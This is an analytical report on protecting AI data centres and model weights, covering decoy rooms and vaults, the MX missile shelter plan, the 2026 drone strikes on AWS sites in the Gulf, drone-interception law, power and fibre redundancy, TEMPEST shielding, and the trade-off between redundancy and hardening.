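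A separate experiment, *The Moonraker Study* (Shade, Rogers and colleagues, 2020), tested deception on the computers themselves and found that it was effective at preventing participants from completing a particular theft. This agrees with Tularosa's results, which makes it less likely that one network's design explains the effect. However, the Tularosa participants had only a day, and more than half said their usual assignments lasted a week or longer. An attacker with months might be far more patient. The participants also faced no live defenders and no risk of arrest.

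### What gives a decoy away

A decoy that is convincing on its own can fail when someone compares it with its surroundings. Guan and Cao studied this problem in *Cyber-Physical Deception Through Coordinated IoT Honeypots* (2025), using imitations of internet-connected household devices. If an attacker switches off a fake light bulb but a fake camera in the same room still shows a bright picture, the attacker knows something is wrong.

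Their system describes how devices affect each other with logical rules. When an attacker changes one decoy, the system uses these rules to update every other decoy the change should affect. If the attacker turns off the bulb, the system switches the camera to video recorded with the light off. For an outdoor camera, the system picks footage to match the time of day and adds fog or rain to match the local weather.

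Volunteers then used a web page to control real devices, coordinated decoys, or decoys that did not react to each other. Guan and Cao told them there was a 50% chance the devices were real and asked them to judge whether they were.

| What the volunteers faced | Outdoor camera judged real | Bulb and camera judged real |
|---|---|---|
| Real devices | 23 of 29 | 19 of 22 |
| Coordinated decoys | 21 of 26 | 18 of 23 |
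| Uncoordinated decoys | 10 of 24 | 3 of 24 |

The uncoordinated decoys clearly failed, and the evidence is strongest for the bulb. Guan and Cao also conclude that people could not tell the coordinated decoys from real devices, but with groups this small, a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed. The volunteers were playing attackers, and the web page let them try only a few things. A professional with unrestricted access might have found a relationship that the rules left out.

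Industrial equipment produces many physically related readings, which a convincing decoy must reproduce. *Model Driven Deception for Defense of Operational Technology Environments* (Edgar, Hofer and Feghali, 2020) uses the example of a valve. If someone closes it, sensors downstream should show the flow falling and then stopping, so a decoy valve needs a simulation of the pipes connected to it. Edgar and colleagues tried two machine-learning methods for predicting such readings, including those of a chilled-water system, to imitate the physics well enough to keep an attacker interested.

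A false cooling controller built this way could waste a remote saboteur's time and raise an alarm, but it would not fool someone next to the pipes who could feel that the pipes were warm.

### From networks to buildings

A network attacker can see only what the network sends back, and often has to touch something that can raise an alert in order to look. An intruder in a building can see light under a door, hear fans or notice a worn floor from several metres away without setting anything off. A physical decoy therefore has to seem real to several senses before anyone touches it.

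An intruder can also recognize a physical decoy more easily than a network decoy. The red teamers kept attacking decoys because an exploit can fail for many reasons other than the target being fake. An intruder who opens a room and finds no computers has only one explanation to consider, so a bare room delays them for a few seconds, not the four minutes in the earlier example. A locked safe is more like a network decoy, because an intruder can spend a long time on it without learning that it is empty.

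Software can cheaply add 50 decoy computers to a network or move them around, but decoy rooms are expensive and fixed in place. Someone who studies a site for a year can work out which doors people use, and that information will probably still be correct on the night of the break-in.

Decoys may work better in buildings than in the Tularosa experiment, where participants could hunt for them all day without consequence. An intruder who has opened one false room has to decide whether to continue when guards may be on the way, and some would give up. The experiments described here don't appear to have measured how many, because none of them put an attacker at physical risk.

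### The MX missile shelters

The US plan for its MX nuclear missile addressed the problem of static decoys by moving them. In 1979 the Carter administration decided to hide 200 missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. Each missile would have 22 decoys and its own cluster of 23 shelters. A large truck would shuffle the missile and decoys between the shelters, so Soviet planners would have to aim at all 23 to be sure of hitting one missile.

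The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981), a study by an agency that advised the US Congress, examined the plan in detail. It assumed that a warhead aimed at a shelter had an 85% chance of destroying it. With S shelters, W attacking warheads and no more than one warhead per shelter, the expected number of surviving missiles is

$$M=\frac{S-0.85\,W}{23}$$

The study projected that the Soviet Union could aim 7,000 warheads at the system by 1990. Keeping 100 missiles safe would then take 8,250 shelters. If the number of warheads rose to 12,000 by 1995, the United States would need 12,500 shelters, or 850 more for every 1,000 extra warheads. Shelters took so long to build that the government would have to decide whether to build more before it knew whether the Soviet Union would add the warheads.

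| Shelters | Missiles | Estimated cost, in billions of 1980 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 4,600 | 200 | 43.5 |
| 8,250 | 360 | 62.4 |
| 12,500 | 550 | 82.6 |

The costs include building the system and running it for ten years. They exclude damage to the region, where construction might ruin thousands of square miles of rangeland, according to the study. GAO's *The MX Weapon System* also warned Congress that nobody could yet predict the final size or cost, and that keeping the missiles' locations secret might mean restricting public activity nearby.

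The plan depended on making decoys indistinguishable from missiles weighing nearly 100 tons. The Office of Technology Assessment counted dozens of signs that might reveal the difference. To defeat a metal detector, for example, a decoy might need the right amount of metal in the right places. The Office called this work the equivalent of a new technology and thought some doubt would remain even after testing. If the Soviet Union learned which shelters held missiles, it could aim at 200 shelters instead of 4,600, and most of the money spent on building them would have been wasted.

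The study also considered combining decoys with a defence that could shoot down the first warhead aimed at each missile. An attacker who didn't know which shelter held the missile would then have to send two warheads to every shelter. The defence could therefore have the same effect as doubling the number of shelters, but the Air Force would have had to hide it too, by making it look like a missile from outside. A similar approach could work in a building. If only one of five identical rooms contains a very strong inner barrier, an intruder who doesn't know which one has to bring the tools for it to all five.

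The Reagan administration took office in January 1981 doubtful about the shelters and, according to the Heritage Foundation's *MX Deployment*, set up a panel in March to review the alternatives. President Reagan abandoned the shelter plan that October, before any shelters went into service, so nobody found out whether the secret would have held. The planning still shows how expensive a decoy becomes when the opponent has good sensors, plenty of time and the ability to attack every target at once.

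### Decoys at an AI facility

An MX missile in a closed shelter gave off little that an outsider could measure, but a data hall full of accelerators draws a great deal of power, nearly all of which becomes heat that the cooling system has to remove. A decoy that matched the power draw and heat of a 100-megawatt hall would use 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $53 million a year.

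An empty hall with dark windows and a locked door would be a far cheaper decoy than one filled with running equipment, but a thermal camera outside the fence might reveal that it is empty. Heat would also be easier to fake than the real hall's thick bundles of optical fibre, regular deliveries of replacement parts and visits from technicians. Builders, fire inspectors and the power company handle drawings that show where equipment goes. Even if each saw only part of the site, an intruder with several years to prepare could combine what they knew.

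An operator who is already paying to power a decoy hall might as well put working computers in it. Several similar halls on one campus can serve as decoys for each other if only one holds the most sensitive weights. This costs little extra, but a large training run may use every hall at once, which makes each one a real target. The decoys also don't divert chip thieves, since every hall contains chips worth stealing.

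Decoys are even less useful against a saboteur who wants to cut the power. A spare transformer can draw an attack away from the main one just as a fake can, but the fake costs money without being able to supply power. The operator can switch to the spare if the main transformer is hit, so the spare is useful even if the attacker can tell the two apart.

A small vault for encryption keys is much easier to imitate. Suppose the stored weights are useless without a key, which the operator keeps in a device about the size of a server. The device uses little power, needs no visible cooling plant and rarely needs repair. The operator could afford to put a working device in each of five vaults, so an intruder would find the right equipment in every one.

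Staff behaviour would then be the most likely giveaway. If two people visit the real vault every week and nobody visits the others, anyone who watches the corridor for two weeks will know which vault is real. All five vaults need the same visits, the same locks and the same response to alarms. If each visit takes two people an hour, visiting all five takes ten hours of staff time a week instead of two.

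Five vaults protect a key better when each holds a share of it than when four are decoys. The operator can split the key mathematically into five shares, any three of which are enough to rebuild it, and put one in each vault. An intruder then has to open three vaults, even if an insider reveals the whole arrangement. With four decoys, an intruder would also open three vaults on average, but might find the real one on the first try, and an insider could reveal which it is.

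In the earlier example, each door had a sensor with an 80% chance of detecting a break-in, the thief needed four minutes per vault, and the guards were five minutes away. Decoys gave the guards a 75% chance of arriving in time. Splitting the key into shares raises that to 96%, because the guards arrive in time if either of the first two vaults raises an alarm. The operator can also lose two vaults to fire or sabotage and still recover the key. Neither arrangement protects the key while the computers are using it, so a thief may attack the data hall instead.

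This comparison suggests that an operator should use decoys mainly to detect people. A few cabinets or false key devices that nobody has reason to open would cost little and would help detect some of the insiders whom vetting misses. Almeshekah and colleagues similarly recommend adding deception to a security system without making it a primary defence. The site loses only one alarm if an intruder learns about one of these decoys, but a design that depends on hiding which hall is real can fail if one electrician carelessly reveals it.

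### When decoys mislead guards and rescuers

A decoy vault that fools an intruder may also fool the guards, who may then defend the wrong vault. Guards who know which vault is real may treat an alarm from a false one as unimportant, even though it is probably more reliable than most alarms on the site. They need to respond to it as quickly as to any other, because its purpose is to show where the intruder is.

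An intruder who knows about a decoy can also use it as a diversion. If an accomplice sets off the alarm in a false vault three minutes from the real one and every available guard goes there, the intruder gains at least three minutes. The operator can avoid this by keeping some guards near the real target, but their position is a clue to which target is real unless guards also stand near the false ones.

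Decoys also need upkeep. A few years after installation, the people who designed them may have left, and someone short of space may start storing real equipment in a decoy room, which has false labels and weaker protection. An engineer might even connect a decoy computer to the network it was meant to protect. Somebody has to keep an accurate list of the decoys, and that list becomes one of the most useful documents on the site to steal.

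A false floor plan endangers fire crews more than anyone else, because they need to know quickly which rooms may contain people, batteries or fire-suppression gas that displaces oxygen. Marked escape routes and hazard labels should therefore be accurate, even on a decoy. The operator can keep a true plan in the control room and hand it to the crew at the gate, but the fire service needs to walk through the building beforehand, so its officers will also know which rooms are decoys.

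## Attacks that need no entry

Fences, doors and guards work against people who have to get inside. A drone can fly over them, and a power failure many kilometres away can stop the computers.

The timing method used for break-ins can also describe a drone attack, but a drone leaves the defender very little time. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres a second. If a sensor at the fence detects it, a building 400 metres inside has eight seconds' warning. Radar that detects it 10 kilometres away gives 200 seconds, which is still less than the five minutes the SL5 draft allows for an alarm response. Guards on foot could do little against a drone even if they arrived in time.

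### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against Gulf states that host American forces, and some of the drones damaged data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). At first AWS said only that "objects" had struck one of its sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), causing sparks and fire, according to The Stack's *Get your data out now, says AWS on ME-CENTRAL-1*. Nearly 36 hours after first reporting disruption, it confirmed that drones had directly hit two sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain.

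AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). At one UAE site, the fire department shut off the generators as well as the mains supply. Backup generators therefore can't keep a site running when firefighters need the power off.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the attack is believed to be the first deliberate air strike on data centres. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, and Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had targeted the Bahrain site to find out how such centres support the enemy's military. AWS says the drone missed that site. Nobody has shown publicly whether the strikes affected any military computing.

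AWS had planned for failures, but not for this many at once. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", groups of one or more data centres that can take over from each other. The zones are physically separate but lie within 100 kilometres of one another. That distance protects against a fire or a local power cut, but not against a military campaign against a small country. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes knocked out two of the UAE's three zones together, which defeated standard recovery plans. If three equal zones each run at two-thirds of capacity, any two can carry all the work when the third fails, but one alone can carry only half.

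AWS confirmed another disruption in Bahrain on 24 March, after further drone attacks, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). An Iranian strike reportedly damaged Amazon's operations there again around the start of April. *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) relays the *Financial Times*' account, which rests on one unnamed source. Bahrain's government confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but did not name the company. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles. *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026) reported the claim as unverified.

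AWS's estimates of the recovery time kept growing. In early March it expected a "prolonged" recovery, and by 30 April it said recovery would take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September it said it could not restore access to its Bahrain region, or to data held only in one of the UAE zones. AWS said in a status update that the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

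Most Bahrain customers avoided the worst effects by moving their work abroad after the first zone failed in March and before the second failed in April. Others restored backups they had kept elsewhere. Customers whose only copies were in the lost zones had nothing to restore. An AI developer in their position could lose a model permanently.

### Who may stop a drone

Outside wartime, a drone over a data centre is more likely to carry a camera than a bomb. As US law stood at the start of 2026, a private company could watch the drone but generally could not legally stop it. Federal law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a serious crime. Other laws prohibit private companies from jamming a drone's radio link, and taking control of the drone could break the laws on hacking and wiretapping.

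Congress has given the departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security power to stop drones in defined circumstances. In December 2025 it extended similar powers to state and local police and prison agencies whose officers have completed federal training. Private security guards did not get these powers, even at sites the government considers critical.

Detecting drones carries less legal risk. Cameras and microphones aimed at the sky raise few legal problems, and radar mainly needs the right radio licence. Most drones must also broadcast an identification signal, which anyone may receive. But equipment that reads the messages between a drone and its pilot may count as illegal interception.

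The law in the United Kingdom is similar. The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 lets police order a pilot to land a drone, and senior officers can authorise interference with one in some cases. A company that jammed a drone's radio link would break the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006. The British government classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, but this did not give their operators any power to bring drones down.

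An operator in either country therefore needs an arrangement with the police, who may arrive after the drone has left. Until the police arrive, staff can record its path, look for the pilot and postpone sensitive deliveries. Both governments have been revising their rules, so an operator should get current legal advice before buying equipment that does more than detect drones.

### Power, cooling and fibre

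A data centre also depends on equipment that is hard to protect. According to an analyst whom Kahn quotes, losing some of the outdoor cooling units can take a whole site offline. The power grid, water supply and fibre-optic cables are beyond the fence and usually belong to other companies. The operator cannot put guards along all of them.

Operators usually guard against this by having more than one power and telecoms supply, but a second supply is useful only if it fails separately from the first. Two power lines may come from the same substation, and two telecoms companies may rent space in the same underground duct. The operator can't tell this from a contract with a second supplier, so it has to trace the physical routes.

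Generators can replace grid power, but large AI sites would need a lot of fuel. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour. A 100-megawatt site would use about 600,000 litres a day, and a one-gigawatt campus about six million litres, or 200 road tankers' worth. Fuel deliveries might not arrive during a war or a regional disaster.

Training tolerates interruptions better than most computing. If the operator saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop wastes half an hour of work on average, plus the time to restart. An AI developer can therefore reasonably buy less backup power for a training hall than a bank would for its payment system. Alarms, cameras and door controllers still need their own backup power, because a power cut may be the first step of a break-in.

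Cutting cables does more harm to AI sites that serve customers than to isolated training sites. The SL5 draft allows no connection to outside networks, so a single isolated hall could keep training without external fibre, but a site that serves customers needs fibre to reach them. Seventeen submarine cables pass through the Red Sea and carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa. In March 2026, both that route and the Strait of Hormuz were in conflict zones. A data centre in the Gulf could lose contact with many of its users in a war even if the building were undamaged.

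### Spare sites and extra copies

Spare capacity elsewhere protects a service against nearly every kind of failure, including drones. If a service needs computing power D and runs on n equal sites, surviving the loss of any k of them takes a total capacity of

$$C=\frac{n}{n-k}\,D$$

The cost can be very large for AI. *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a *Wall Street Journal* article in the Hindustan Times, gives an estimate of at least $50 billion per gigawatt of AI capacity. The table applies that price to a service that needs one gigawatt and must survive losing two sites. The last column assumes that every site holds the weights and that each has an independent 2% chance per year of having them stolen. The 2% figure is only illustrative.

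| Sites | Total capacity needed | Cost | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 GW | $150 billion | 5.9% |
| 4 | 2 GW | $100 billion | 7.8% |
| 6 | 1.5 GW | $75 billion | 11.4% |
| 10 | 1.25 GW | $62.5 billion | 18.3% |

Spreading the work over more sites makes resilience much cheaper but gives thieves more places to try. Duplicated costs would reduce the savings, because each small site needs its own guards, power connections and secure rooms.

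The SL5 draft makes dispersal harder still. Every linked facility must meet all of the draft's requirements, including those for a remote office. The innermost systems, which have direct access to the weights, must each stay within a single facility. Links between sites need two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Even then, Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the strongest states.

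They accept that these limits may make it infeasible to spread one training run over several sites. As a speculative workaround, they suggest that the sites work separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media. Serving a finished model from several sites is much simpler because each site can work without the others.

A developer who mainly fears losing the model, and can tolerate losing the service for a while, needs only one extra copy. It can be encrypted and stored in a distant vault, with the key kept somewhere else, so that a thief would have to rob both places to use it. A few terabytes of storage cost almost nothing compared with a spare data hall. However, data laws can restrict where the copy is kept. The UAE normally has strict rules on where domestic companies keep their data, and it let some of them move data abroad only after the strikes.

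### Signals that leave the building

A thief may also be able to collect information without touching the building. Whenever the current in a wire changes, the wire gives off a faint radio signal, and the pattern of that signal can depend on the data being processed. In 1985 the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that someone could rebuild the picture on a computer screen from its stray signals with little more than a modified television set. A hall full of accelerators is a harder target than one screen, because thousands of chips produce overlapping signals.

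Leaking signals endanger keys, passwords and short messages much more than model weights, because the weights contain far more data. If a receiver could extract 1,000 bits a second without error, it would take about 250 years to collect a terabyte of weights, but only a quarter of a second to collect a 256-bit encryption key. A thief who also has an encrypted copy of the weights could then use the stolen key to decrypt them.

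TEMPEST is the US government's name for its work on such leaks and for the standards that limit them. The SL5 draft requires TEMPEST protection throughout the Red Zone, built in from the start as far as is practical. Radio shielding in the walls keeps signals inside, and racks that process protected models need their own shielded enclosure as well. Dedicated equipment smooths the power supply, because an eavesdropper could otherwise learn something from small fluctuations on the line. The smoothing would not hide a hall's total consumption, so the power company could still tell roughly when a large training run began.

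Engineers measure shielding in decibels:

$$A=10\log_{10}\frac{P_{\text{inside}}}{P_{\text{outside}}}$$

Here P is the power of the signal on each side of the shield. In open air, that power falls with the square of the distance, so a wide car park is a poor substitute for a shielded wall. Moving a receiver from 10 metres away to 100 metres weakens the signal by only 20 decibels, while a 60-decibel shield has the same effect as moving the receiver 1,000 times further away.

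Gaps can greatly weaken a shield. If a worn door seal lets through one ten-thousandth of the signal's power, the room has only 40 decibels of protection in that direction, even if its walls provide 100. Data halls need many openings for pipes, air ducts and power cables, so keeping the shield intact is likely to be harder there than in an office. The draft requires every such opening to preserve the shielding. The shield also needs repeated testing, because a technician may drill through a wall to fit a new pipe without knowing what the wall is for.

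Sound can also carry information out of a room. The draft requires walls that meet Sound Group 3 or 4 of the intelligence community's standard. At Group 3, someone outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it. These walls protect conversations more than the machines' computation, so they are most useful in offices, since people rarely hold meetings in noisy machine rooms.

### Redundancy or hardening

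Operators and security analysts disagree about how much to spend on defending against attacks from the air. The SL5 draft offers little guidance. Availability is one of its aims, but its list of attack routes, which includes insiders and side-channel attacks, omits air strikes.

The case for relying on redundancy is that it protects against everyday failures as well as wars. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame told Chan that Amazon generally designs its services so that losing one data centre has little effect. In March 2026 the disruption stayed local, whereas some of AWS's earlier software faults caused outages around the world. An operator with a limited budget could reasonably conclude that spare capacity prevents more downtime than reinforcing buildings with concrete. Air defence is also a job for the state, which has the radar, the interceptors and the legal authority to use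 them.

Amazon and Microsoft are acting on a similar view. They said in August that they would still open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of 2026. They are betting that the war will end, and improving the defences of a Gulf project may be cheaper than starting again somewhere less favourable.

Zachary Kallenborn of King's College London expects more physical attacks on data centres if they become hubs for military information. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment warned that the attacks would not be limited to the Middle East. Chris McGuire, a former US official, suggested that Gulf data centres might need missile defence.

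Their best answer to the argument for redundancy is that AI has little spare computing capacity. The head of one AWS partner company says in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) that computing for AI is scarce. A bank can move its app to another region in a few days, but a developer who loses a one-gigawatt training campus may find no other campus to rent. AI campuses are also far larger than the cloud sites that Iran hit, which makes them easier targets.

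The UAE had planned a five-gigawatt AI campus on a single site of 26 square kilometres. After Iranian attacks, officials expect to spread most of it across the country, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. Officials are also considering blast-resistant concrete, air defences, extra backup power and cooling, and building some facilities underground or inside mountains. The first phase is expected to go ahead on the original site with some changes. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is proceeding as planned.

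Supporters of redundancy can reply that hardening has limits too. An underground hall still has to release its heat at the surface, so some cooling equipment stays exposed. Interceptors also miss some targets. Iran sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles towards the UAE during the war, and a defence that stopped 95% of them would have let about 140 through. If 20 drones attacked one site and the defence had an independent 95% chance of stopping each, at least one would get through 64% of the time.

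Much of the disagreement comes down to how likely an attack is at a particular place. If an attack would destroy a site worth L, has a yearly chance p of happening, and hardening would prevent a share r of such losses, then hardening is worth up to

$$V=p\,r\,L$$

a year. For a $50 billion campus and hardening that prevents half of the losses, a 2% yearly risk would justify spending $500 million a year. A risk of one in 10,000 would justify only $2.5 million. The same company could sensibly pay for hardening in the Gulf and rely on spare capacity in a country with no hostile neighbour in range.

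Replacement cost may also be too low a value for L. AWS had not repaired its damaged sites after six months, and a long interruption could cost some AI developers more than the buildings and chips. Thiergart and colleagues expect a developer close to automating its own research to gain more from that research than from serving customers. Such a developer might put L well above $50 billion and would have reason to pay for expensive protection even where an attack is unlikely.
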